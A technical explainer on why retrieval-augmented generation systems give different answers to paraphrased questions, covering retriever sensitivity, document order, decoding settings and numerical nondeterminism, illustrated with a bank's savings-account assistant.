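Rewording can also improve retrieval, and again the effect is larger for BM25. In *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), a test of search in Greek statutes, a language model rewrote the questions to make them easier to search with. The share of relevant articles that BM25 returned in its top 100 rose from 36% to 60%, while the share for a dense retriever rose from 67% to 73%. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) also found the largest gains with BM25.

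Other kinds of rewording reverse the order, hurting neural retrievers more than keyword retrievers such as BM25. *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models* (2024) reports that changing the word order or the small function words had little effect on BM25, but that dense retrievers performed significantly worse under query variations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (2021) also found that changes in how natural a query sounds hurt keyword models less than models based on transformers, the architecture behind modern language models.

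*Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) shows both patterns in one experiment. It compares a dense retriever with SPLADE, a learned relative of keyword search, on a score that rewards placing relevant papers near the top. Conversational rewording lowered the dense retriever's score by 11.6% and SPLADE's by 2.3%. Semi-technical rewording lowered them by 9.9% and 14.2% respectively, while keyword-heavy rewording raised both slightly. Which method handles rewording better depends on the kind of rewording, so a bank choosing between them has to test the kinds its own customers use.

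Changing the search method may not help much. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which the model decides when to search. Spelling errors in 2Wiki questions reduced one such system's accuracy by almost the same amount with both retrievers, from 63.4% to 50.6% with BM25 and from 59.2% to 45.8% with a dense retriever. The generator also read the misspelled questions, so retrieval may not account for the whole loss.

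According to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), changing one token affects a short keyword-style query more than a longer one, because the longer one has other words that carry the same meaning. A small rewording is therefore more likely to change the documents retrieved for a customer who types only "close savings" than for one who writes a full sentence.

### How much retrieval suffers: Out of Style

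In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with two dense retrievers, nine generators and four question sets. They had GPT-4o-mini make questions less formal, harder to read or more polite. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" They also added typos to some questions and translated others into Afrikaans and back.

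Rewording lowered Recall@5, which measures whether the top five passages contain the reference answer. The average drop was 16.7% for Contriever, an older dense retriever, and 13.3% for the newer ModernBERT Embed. Translation caused the largest drop (19.6%), followed by typos (18.5%), and politeness caused the smallest (6.5%).

The largest fall in recall was Contriever's on informal versions of MS MARCO questions, which come from real Bing searches. Its recall fell by 40.41% in relative terms, from 0.25 on the original wordings to about 0.15. On the same questions, ModernBERT Embed's recall fell by 15.6%, from 0.40 to about 0.34.

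Many of the missing passages had only dropped below the cut-off. With typos, Contriever's loss was 22.2% for the top five but 12.0% for the top 100. This fits the savings-account example, since a small change in score can push a document out of the top five but rarely sends it to the bottom of the list.

Cao and colleagues then compared complete systems with generators that had no documents. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, rewording lowered the share of correct answers by 22.53% with retrieval and by 10.78% without it. They conclude that retriever errors carry over into the answers. That is plausible, but the two drops are measured from different starting points. Without documents, a model mainly answers questions about famous people and things correctly, and it may also recognize these more easily in an unusual wording. A system with retrieval can also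 lose more correct answers and still have more left than a model without documents.

A larger generator only partly offset the performance loss. When Cao and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 72-billion-parameter version, the loss on hard-to-read PopQA questions fell from 22.4% to 16.3%, but the loss on translated questions stayed at about 33%.

These figures may overstate the effect of ordinary paraphrasing, because some of the rewrites introduced errors into the questions. In one published example, translation turned the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey". Annotators judged that 94.67% of a sample of 250 rewrites kept the original answer, but their rules allowed up to two altered characters in a name. Customers do misspell names, but that is a different problem from writing "shut down" instead of "close".

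The main scores also depend on matching the text of the reference answer. On informal MS MARCO questions, the largest Qwen model's score fell 20.7% under text matching but only 4.1% when an LLM judge graded the answers. Recall@5 also relies on matching the answer's text, so the 40.41% may partly reflect how strict text matching is.

Recall, like accuracy, does not measure consistency. If a retriever finds the answer for two wordings of a question but in five entirely different passages each time, its recall stays the same even though the two sets of passages have no overlap.

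### Queries that people wrote, and a score that counts rank

Information retrieval researchers studied this problem before retrieval-augmented generation existed. To build the *UQV100* collection (2016), Bailey, Moffat and colleagues asked 263 crowd workers to read short descriptions of 100 information needs and write the queries they would use. After cleaning, the collection had 5,736 distinct queries. In *Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations* (2017), they ran these queries on five search systems.

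They measured consistency with rank-biased overlap, which counts agreement near the top of the list more heavily. If S_d and T_d are the first d documents of two rankings, then

RBO = (1 − φ) × Σ_{d≥1} φ^(d−1) × |S_d ∩ T_d| / d

Rank-biased overlap models a reader who continues to each next result with probability φ. Bailey and colleagues set φ to 0.9, so this reader looks at ten results on average. For each information need, they merged the rankings from all its queries into a consensus ranking. A system's consistency is the average rank-biased overlap between its individual rankings and this consensus.

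For the bank's five chunks, the rank-biased overlap can be quite different from the Jaccard similarity. The right-hand column applies the formula to the first five positions only, rescaled so that identical lists score 1:

| Change to the list A, B, C, D, E | Jaccard similarity | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A new chunk replaces E, in fifth place | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| A new chunk replaces A, in first place | 0.67 | 0.50 |
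| The same five chunks in reverse order | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Rank-biased overlap is not necessarily the better choice for a retrieval-augmented system, because the generator receives all five chunks, whereas a person may stop reading after two results. How much the order of the chunks affects the answer depends on the generator.

The five search systems scored between 0.32 and 0.44, and none was reliably the most consistent across information needs. These scores are not comparable with the Con-RAG overlaps because they use a different formula and longer lists. The crowd workers' queries were also not always paraphrases of each other, since two people who read the same description may search for different parts of it.

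Bailey and colleagues also tested whether rankings that stayed more consistent across rewordings were more relevant. The correlation between consistency and relevance was moderate, between 0.53 and 0.70, for measures that include results far down the list, but only 0.25 to 0.40 for measures that give most weight to the first few results. Generators usually receive only those first few results, so consistent retrieval is weak evidence that the documents they receive are relevant.

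### When different documents change the answer

Two queries for the same information can return equally relevant lists with no results in common. Bailey and colleagues give the example of someone looking for authoritative newspapers. One query returns *The Guardian*, *Die Zeit* and two others, while another returns *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and two others.

Replacing every retrieved chunk can also be harmless if the question has a single answer, such as the bank's phone number, and many chunks contain it. Replacing one irrelevant chunk with another is harmless too, provided that the new one doesn't distract the generator.

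Replacing E with F is harmful if only E contains the answer, such as the notice period for closing an account. The second customer's prompt then doesn't include the notice period, so the generator must guess, rely on its training or reply that it has no answer.

Conflicting documents can be worse, because each answer is faithful to a retrieved document and neither looks like a failure. For example, a bank may have this year's and last year's fee schedules in the same collection. The texts are nearly identical, so their scores are nearly equal and a slight rewording can reverse their order. If only one schedule makes the top five results, two customers who word the same question differently can be told different fees, one of them out of date.

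In all of these cases except the newspapers and the phone number, the overlap could be 0.67. Jaccard similarity doesn't distinguish losing a passage that contains the answer from replacing a duplicate, so a team should also record, for each wording, whether the top five include a passage that answers the question. A retriever that finds one for all five paraphrases has succeeded even if the overlap is low. If it finds one for only three of the five, whether a user's question retrieves the evidence depends on how they word it.

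Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, points out that searching chunks for the answer's text produces false hits, because short answers such as "South" or "5,000" occur in many unrelated chunks. Muthyam instead counted a hit only if the chunk came from the paragraph for which the question was written, but this rule rejects any other paragraph that states the same fact. The bank's staff could avoid both errors by marking every chunk that answers each question, at least for the few hundred questions where a mistake would be expensive.

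### When no wording finds the right documents

A retriever may also be unable to return the right combination of documents for any wording. Weller and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for retrievers that represent each text by a single vector. Suppose there are n documents, and for every possible set of k documents some query should return exactly that set. Suppose also that every document in the set must outscore every other document by at least 2γ. If the vectors have length 1 and d dimensions, then

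C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof starts from the fact that two queries returning different sets by this margin must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and only a limited number of them fit into the available space.

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, an embedding needs at least 52 dimensions to be able to return every possible top 10, and at least 3,296 for every possible top 1,000. For a top five, the minimum is 27. Typical embeddings have several hundred dimensions, so the theorem alone doesn't limit a system like the bank's.

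Real embedding models fail well before the theoretical limit. In a larger version of Weller and colleagues' test, with 50,000 documents and two relevant documents per question, the best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the relevant documents in their top 100, while BM25 scored almost perfectly. Training an embedding model on similar examples barely helped.

The first step of the proof also applies to paraphrases. With γ = 0.1, if two wordings have vectors with a cosine above 0.98 but retrieve different sets of documents, then at least one of the searches had a margin below 0.2 between the lowest-scoring document it retrieved and the highest-scoring one it left out. None of this measures how often two paraphrases retrieve different documents.

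The experiments also show that a retriever could return the same documents for every wording and still miss a necessary passage. A bank should check for this before trying to make retrieval more consistent. It can't predict these failures from the theorem, which doesn't identify which combinations a given model will miss.

### How the size of the chunks matters

Chunk size can determine whether the phone and branch procedures can be retrieved separately. If both are in one 512-token chunk, the retriever returns them together. If the same page is split into 100-token chunks, each procedure has its own vector and score, so one can make the top five without the other.

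Smaller chunks also make overlap scores harder to interpret. Two wordings may retrieve different chunks of the same page, which count as different documents even though a comparison by page would show full agreement. With larger chunks, replacing one chunk changes much more of the text in the prompt. Overlap scores from systems with different chunk sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

Cutting documents into chunks can remove an answer from the collection, and then no rewording of the question can retrieve it. Muthyam cut Wikipedia paragraphs into chunks that did not overlap and discarded very short leftovers. At 80 tokens per chunk, 23 of 500 questions lost their answer, compared with 3 at 140 tokens.

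Retrieving more chunks can compensate, but it can also make the answers worse. When Muthyam raised the number of chunks (k) from 2 to 5, the retriever found the right paragraph for 83.4% of questions, up from 72.6%. But answer quality, measured by word overlap with the reference, peaked at k = 3 (0.540) and fell to 0.426 at k = 5. The generator was a small model with room for only about 450 tokens of documents, so a current model could probably handle more chunks. Muthyam also didn't reword the questions, so the experiment didn't measure whether retrieving more chunks makes answers more consistent.

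### Different documents for the identical question

Retrieval can also vary even when the wording stays the same. Comparing a question with every chunk in a large collection is slow, so many systems use approximate search, which checks only some of the chunks. A popular method, HNSW, links each chunk to some of its neighbors and follows these links towards the question's vector. It can miss a chunk that a full comparison would have put in the top five.

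Approximate search can return the same results every time. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) built several kinds of index five times each, using the same saved vectors and fixed random seeds. Every run returned identical rankings, even when they spread the search over four machines. A bank that gets different documents for the identical question should therefore first check whether something in its setup has changed.

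One possible cause is the order in which the documents entered the index. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) found that HNSW is sensitive to this order. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), shuffling the order improved search accuracy by 1.98 percentage points on average on one collection and by 0.12 on another. Rebuilding an index from the same documents can therefore change what customers get. Adding new documents can also change it, as the discussion of repeated runs explains.

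When the index is stored on disk, search results can depend on which disk reads finish first, as in the system described in *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026). In one of its modes, the top 10 results changed for only 5 of 10,000 queries across eight runs. In another, only 35.85% of queries kept the same top 100 across the runs, but 99.66% kept the same top 40. A generator that receives only the top five documents would therefore rarely be affected.

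Numerical precision has a smaller effect than wording. Wang and Tallent found that storing numbers in a less precise format moved an embedding by at most about 0.006. The distance between the two wordings in the earlier calculation was 0.49, roughly 80 times as large, although the embedding models were different. A shift of 0.006 could still change the order of two documents with nearly equal scores. Submitting the identical question several times shows whether the retrieved documents change even when the wording doesn't. If they do, part of the low overlap between paraphrases is not caused by their wording.

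## How the generator answers differently from the same documents

Suppose the retriever returns the same five chunks in the same order for the savings-account customer who wrote "close" and the one who wrote "shut down". The software uses greedy decoding, so nothing is random. The two customers can still get different answers because each prompt includes the customer's own wording.

### How a small change in probability reverses an answer

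At each step, the generator gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If s_t is the score of token t,

P(t) = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

Suppose the five chunks describe closing an account both by phone and at a branch. The first token of the answer might have these probabilities:

| First token | "How do I close…" | "What steps should I take to shut down…" |
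|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Visit | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The only difference is that the second wording raised the score of "Visit" by 0.1. With greedy decoding, the first customer's answer always starts with "Call" and gives a phone number, while the second's always starts with "Visit" and gives directions to a branch. If the software sampled from these probabilities instead, the share of answers starting with "Call" would fall only from 46% to 44%. Greedy decoding makes repeated runs agree, but it can turn a shift of two percentage points into a different answer.

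This happens more easily when the top token's score is only slightly higher than the second token's. Here the difference is ln(0.46/0.44), or about 0.04, so a change of 0.1 in one score is enough to put the other token first. If "Call" had a probability of 0.90 and "Visit" 0.06, the difference would be 2.7, and the same change would not affect the answer.

Long answers have more places where two tokens can be nearly tied. If rewording the question had a 0.5% chance of changing the top choice at each of 200 tokens, the two answers would differ somewhere 63% of the time. Many of these changes would only replace a word with a synonym, but some would change which fact comes next.

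Yu and colleagues observed such reversals inside Qwen2.5-3B, which computes its scores in 36 successive layers. They converted the intermediate result of each layer into token probabilities and calculated

log P(first token of the correct answer) − log P(first token of the wrong answer)

In the last layer, this equals the lead from the example above. For one question with its original wording, the lead of the correct answer, "Greek", grew in the later layers. With two paraphrases, the preference in those layers shifted to a wrong answer, "film" for one and "English" for the other. These are a few selected cases from a model that was given no documents, so they illustrate the process but don't show how common it is.

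### Which passage the answer comes from

In each layer, a language model updates a token's vector by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The weights in this mixture, called attention weights, depend on how well the tokens' vectors match. "Close" and "shut down" have different vectors, so the phone passage may get more weight with one wording and the branch passage with the other. *Same Question, Different Answers* suggests that differences in attention contribute to inconsistent answers, but does not test this.

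The position of the question in the prompt also matters. If the question comes before the documents, its wording can affect the vector of every document token. If it comes after them, the document tokens have the same vectors for both customers, and the wording affects only the question and answer tokens.

Different attention weights are most harmful when the retrieved passages contradict each other. For example, the top five passages might include last year's fee schedule, which lists an "account closure fee" of $25, and this year's, which lists a "charge for closing an account" of $30. One customer asks about the "closure fee", matching the old schedule's wording, and another asks what the bank "charges for closing", which is closer to the new wording. A careful reader would check the dates and answer $30 both times. A generator that gives more weight to matching words could answer $25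 to the first customer and $30 to the second, even though both prompts contain both schedules.

### Documents or trained knowledge

The generator may also have learned an answer in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, tested Llama-3-8B with and without five retrieved Wikipedia passages, using two different retrievers. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer:

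| Question set | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9% | 63.9–67.1% |
| Natural Questions | 25.2% | 40.8–45.8% |
| HotpotQA | 21.4% | 25.7–30.7% |

The model could answer more than half of the TriviaQA questions correctly without any documents. If the documents contain the same answer, they and the model's training both make the same tokens more likely, so rewording the question is unlikely to change the answer. This may help explain why generator consistency in the Con-RAG experiments was highest on TriviaQA.

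When the retrieved documents conflict with what the generator learned in training, the question's wording can affect which answer it gives. For example, a bank may have raised its closure fee from $25 to $30 after the generator's training ended, so only the documents contain the new fee. If one customer's wording resembles the old web pages in the training data, the generator's score for "25" could rise just above its score for "30", and it would give the old fee.

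The generator also relies on what it learned in training when the documents don't contain the answer. The ParaRel experiments by Hagström and colleagues fit this explanation. Atlas's answers became more consistent when every rewording came with the same relevant passages, and less consistent when the shared passages were irrelevant. But irrelevant passages can also distract a model, so the experiments don't show that the inconsistency came from what Atlas learned in training.

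Zhang and colleagues report that models sometimes contradicted the passage with the answer even though it came first in the prompt, the most prominent place. The wrong answer could have come from training or from one of the other four passages. Asking the same question without documents can help show which (discussed under blame).

### How often wording alone changes the answer

*Same Question, Different Answers* measured how wording affects language models that have no retriever or documents. Its four question sets were SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). Of the 13 models, four were from OpenAI and the rest were Llama and Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters.

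GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original question, and any that either an LLM judge or an entailment model found not equivalent to it. They graded each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the grade on the original wording differs from the most common grade on the paraphrases. Two flip rates show the direction of the changes. One is the share of originally correct answers for which the most common grade is no longer "correct", and the other is the share of the remaining answers for which it becomes "correct". These are the results for GPT-4.1 and for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the generators in the Con-RAG experiments, in percent:

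| Model and question set | Accuracy, original wording | Mismatch | Correct answers lost | Other answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleQA | 0.9 | 2.6 | 30.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.9 | 19.0 | 26.9 | 6.0 |
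| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 84.9 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 49.2 | 22.0 | 18.5 | 25.4 |

The first row shows how changes cancel out. Of GPT-4.1's correct SimpleQA responses, 11.3% stopped being correct (4.3% of all questions), while 7.2% of its other responses became correct (4.4% of all questions). Accuracy therefore rose by only 0.1 points, although the grade changed on 13.9% of questions. The remaining changes, on about 5% of questions, were between a wrong answer and no attempt.

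Llama-3.1-8B had a mismatch rate of only 2.6% on SimpleQA because it declined to answer 96% of the questions. The mismatch rate can also understate inconsistency, since two different wrong answers get the same grade.

A stricter score counts a question as correct only if the model answers every wording correctly. GPT-4.1 falls from 94.0% to 70.0% on GSM8K under this score, but faulty paraphrases could explain part of the drop, since a single one can make the model fail a question. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic equivalence checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If each paraphrase independently had a 7.6% chance of changing the question's meaning, almost half of the questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

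The mismatch rate is less vulnerable because it uses the most common grade. Still, when the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 10.6% to 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the pattern is the same under stricter checks. That holds for the weaker models, but for the strongest ones, much of the small effect on arithmetic may come from faulty paraphrases.

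Larger Qwen3 models were generally more consistent, and having a model write out its reasoning before answering helped on average. For Qwen3-32B, reasoning lowered the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA from 13.7% to 9.5% but raised it on SimpleQA from 15.0% to 20.5%. Reasoning probably helps less when the answer is a fact that the model recalls poorly and can't work out.

A bank can't apply these rates to its own assistant, because documents can reduce the effect of wording by supplying a clear answer, or increase it by supplying two conflicting ones. The Con-RAG scores with fixed documents are a closer guide, because those generators had documents to read.

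### Whether longer or more complex questions are to blame

Yu and colleagues compared paraphrases from their trained rewriter that made Qwen2.5-3B's answer wrong with those that left it correct. The two groups overlapped heavily in word count and in the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure, so neither measure reliably separates harmful paraphrases from harmless ones. A bank therefore probably can't prevent most of these failures by shortening and simplifying each question before passing it to the generator.

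The harmful paraphrases were slightly longer and more complex on average, so length and complexity may play a small part. But all the paraphrases came from a rewriter that was trained to cause errors and tended to lengthen questions. Length might matter more in a comparison that included ordinary customers' short, plain questions.

Yu and colleagues also represented each question and its answer together as a single vector, and found that the paraphrase's vector was further from the original's when the paraphrase caused an error. They interpret this as drift in the model's response, but some of the extra distance is built into the measure, because a wrong answer is a different text from a right one. Why a particular wording causes errors is still unknown, as they acknowledge.

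### The order of the documents

Two wordings can retrieve the same documents in a different order. If the bank in the earlier example retrieved six chunks instead of five, both customers would get chunks A to F. But the phone procedure would rank fifth and the branch procedure sixth for the first customer, and the reverse for the second.

The order of the documents can affect the answer because the model processes the prompt from start to end. The vectors for the second document can include information from the first, but not the other way round. Many models also give extra attention to the first tokens in the prompt and to the tokens closest to the answer.

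The retriever sets the order of the six chunks, but the answers differ because the generator is sensitive to that order. The chunks contain the same instructions either way, and a generator that used them equally well in any position would give both customers the same answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured this sensitivity on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. They put the passage with the answer in a fixed position among five and rearranged the other four, which allows 24 orders. Their score, the perturbation success rate, is the share of questions for which rearranging produced a wrong answer. It apparently counts a question if any order fails, since random shuffling lowered the average accuracy of the systems they tested by only a few points. The results for Llama-3-8B, in percent, include two training methods that aim to reduce the effect of position or order:

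| Position of the passage with the answer | No extra training | Pos2Distill | Stable-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 29.5 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 71.4 | 55.8 | 54.7 |
| 3 | 81.9 | 69.4 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 85.5 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 73.2 | 73.0 |

The model did best with the right passage first, but even then, for half of the questions, at least one order of the other passages led to a wrong answer. Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern, and the larger ones were less sensitive to order. The figures probably overstate order sensitivity, because the definition includes questions that the model gets wrong in every order. They also describe the worst of many orders, while a reworded question produces only one new order.

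### Training a generator to depend less on order

Stable-RAG, a training method that Zhang and colleagues presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, first identifies the answers a model gives when its documents are reordered. For each training question, they ran the generator on all 120 orders of the top five documents. They stopped each run just before the first answer token and saved the hidden state, the vector the last layer uses to compute that token's scores. Hidden states that are close together therefore give similar probabilities for that token.

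The next step groups the 120 hidden states. For states h_i and h_j, the similarity is

A_ij = exp(−(1 − cos(h_i, h_j)) / σ)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. A method called spectral clustering treats these similarities as links in a network and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. It also chooses the number of groups, with a minimum of two. The generator then writes out one answer per group, from the state closest to the group's center.

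These answers represented their groups fairly well. Compared with the actual answers for every order in the group, they had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 83.9% for Llama-3-8B and 87.6% for Qwen3-8B. The shortcut reduced the work of labeling answers to about a third. But the model still has to process all 120 prompts, and ten documents would require 3.6 million.

The researchers then compared the answers with the reference answer and built pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer:

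| Result across the orders | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some correct, some wrong | Most frequent correct answer | Most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, and the documents lack the answer | "I don't know" | Most frequent wrong answer |
| All wrong, but the documents contain the answer | Reference answer | "I don't know" |

The training set left out questions that the model answered correctly in every order. The method therefore needs reference answers and doesn't simply train the model towards its dominant answer, which may be wrong. Accuracy fell markedly with only 1,000 training examples and stopped improving beyond about 15,000, so a bank would need a large set of questions with known answers.

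The training itself uses direct preference optimization (DPO). If x is the prompt with the documents in one particular order, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, it minimizes the average of

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

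Zhang and colleagues tested the result on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA with two retrievers. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 48.1% to 50.3% for Qwen3-8B. The best competing method reached 48.8% with Llama and 49.2% with Qwen.

About two-thirds of the gain for Llama-3-8B came from preference training in general. Ordinary DPO, which did not use different orders, averages 50.3% accuracy across the six combinations of question set and retriever. Enforcing stability across orders added about two points on average, but it lowered accuracy in one of the six cases, HotpotQA with the DPR retriever, from 30.4% to 29.5%.

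The evidence on order sensitivity is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Stable-RAG lowered the perturbation success rate by 11 to 23 points, but its advantage over Pos2Distill was at most about two points, which could be chance with 1,000 questions. When the researchers shuffled the documents at random, Stable-RAG's accuracy fell by 0.9 points on Natural Questions, 0.3 on TriviaQA and 1.4 on HotpotQA, while Pos2Distill's fell by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6. The researchers did not report how often answers from different orders agreed. They also did not reword the questions, so the experiments don't show whether Stable-RAG answers paraphrased questions more consistently.

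### Why the fixed-document condition hides the effect of order

In the fixed-document condition, the generator receives the same documents in the same order for every paraphrase, because they all come from a single search. The Con-RAG paper notes that rewording a question can change both which documents are retrieved and how they are ranked, but its three scores don't separate these two effects.

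Suppose one wording retrieves A, B, C, D, E and the other retrieves B, A, C, D, E. The generator answers "phone" to the first and "branch" to the second, so end-to-end consistency is 0. Retriever consistency is 1 because the two sets are identical. With the documents fixed in the first order, the generator answers "phone" to both wordings, so generator consistency is also 1. The propagation gap is therefore 1, which a team could easily take as a sign that the retriever found different documents.

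To detect this, the bank can use greedy decoding and submit one wording several times with the same documents in different orders. If the answers change between orders but not when the bank repeats a single order, the generator is sensitive to order.

Generator consistency may depend on the order in which the test presents the passages. Answers to the paraphrases may agree more often if the passage with the answer comes first than if it comes fifth. Averaging the score over five random orders would give a better estimate, but it would require 25 answers per question instead of five.

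## Sampling and repeated runs of the same question

If a bank customer submits "How do I close my savings account?" twice, and the generator receives the same five chunks in the same order both times, the wording and the documents can't explain a difference between the two answers. Repeat disagreement measures how often a system's answers contradict each other in this situation. Much of this disagreement comes from sampling, which the bank can usually switch off. The rest comes from rounding in the server's arithmetic, which is harder to remove.

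### Temperature, top-p and top-k sampling

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature T before it converts the scores to probabilities:

P(t) = exp(s_t / T) / Σ_u exp(s_u / T)

Suppose only four tokens could start the answer. Their probabilities change with temperature as follows:

| First token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
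| Call | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Visit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Write | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Log | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Chance that two runs start with the same token | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Dividing by zero is impossible, so software treats a temperature of 0 as an instruction to use greedy decoding.

Two other settings exclude improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. This k is separate from the retriever's k, the number of documents it returns. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order of probability, highest first, until their total probability is at least p. At temperature 1, a k of 2 leaves "Call" and "Visit", with probabilities rescaled to 0.625 and 0.375. A p of 0.9 keeps "Write" as well, because the first two add up to only 0.80.

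These limits matter because a vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. Suppose the best token has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the remaining 0.1 equally. At temperature 2, the best token's probability falls below 1%, because each of the 100,000 others gains a little. Real probabilities are less even, but a high temperature can still turn an answer into nonsense.

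### How sampling affects the Con-RAG scores

The main scores in the Con-RAG paper come from greedy decoding, so they measure sensitivity to wording and exclude variation from sampling. A bank whose assistant samples its answers could therefore see more disagreement than these scores show.

The researchers also ran the untrained Qwen-2.5-3B system on ELI5 at four temperatures. The results are in percent:

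| Temperature | Judged accuracy | Judge, end to end | Judge, fixed documents | BLEU, end to end | BLEU, fixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0 | 35.3 | 62.3 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 52.0 | 37.7 | 65.3 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 59.5 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The judge's end-to-end score rose from 35.3 to 37.7 at temperature 0.5, even though sampling would be expected to add disagreement. This can happen when two tokens are nearly tied. In the earlier example, "Call" was two percentage points ahead with one wording and "Visit" with the other, so greedy decoding always gave the two customers different answers. At temperature 0.5, each wording produces each answer about half the time, so the two customers get the same answer about half the time. But sampling also introduces disagreement in pairs that agree under greedy decoding, so the overall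 effect depends on how many pairs of each kind there are.

Another possible explanation is that the answers improved, since better answers might agree more often. Judged accuracy rose by 14 points at temperature 0.5, although word overlap with the reference answers fell slightly, from 22.1 to 21.4. Small models sometimes repeat themselves under greedy decoding, and a little randomness can stop the repetition.

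The 2.4-point rise could just as well be chance. If ELI5 had about 100 questions, as the rounding of the scores suggests, the margin of error on 35.3 could be up to 9 points either way. Another run at temperature 0.5 would also produce different answers, but the paper gives one figure per temperature and no error bars. The sweep clearly shows that the system stops working at temperature 2, but it is not a good reason to set the temperature to 0.5 for consistency.

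The sweep doesn't measure repeat disagreement either, because the two answers in each pair come from different wordings.

A second comparison, on Natural Questions, uses Llama-3.1-8B after Con-RAG training, which rewards the generator for answering paraphrases similarly:

| Decoding | Judged accuracy | Judge, end to end | Judge, fixed documents | BLEU, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.0 | 59.3 | 75.5 | 22.8 |
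| Temperature 0.5 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 74.0 | 20.2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 72.3 | 18.4 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 71.8 | 17.9 |

Every form of sampling lowered agreement, by 1 to 4 points on the judge's scores. Each drop is small enough to be noise, but they all go in the same direction. Even the lowest end-to-end score, 55.5, is above the 53.2 that the untrained generator reached with greedy decoding. The researchers did not sample from the untrained generator on this question set. Sampling might affect the untrained generator more, since training for agreement probably concentrates probability on fewer answers.

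### Why greedy decoding can still give different answers

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.

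A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch because this is faster. The batch size can affect the order in which the software adds numbers, so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the system at that moment.

Horace He identified this as the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. According to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the post, the load on a server varies unpredictably, whereas a language model's computation usually has no step that depends on the order in which parallel processor cores finish. A common explanation had been that this order is unpredictable.

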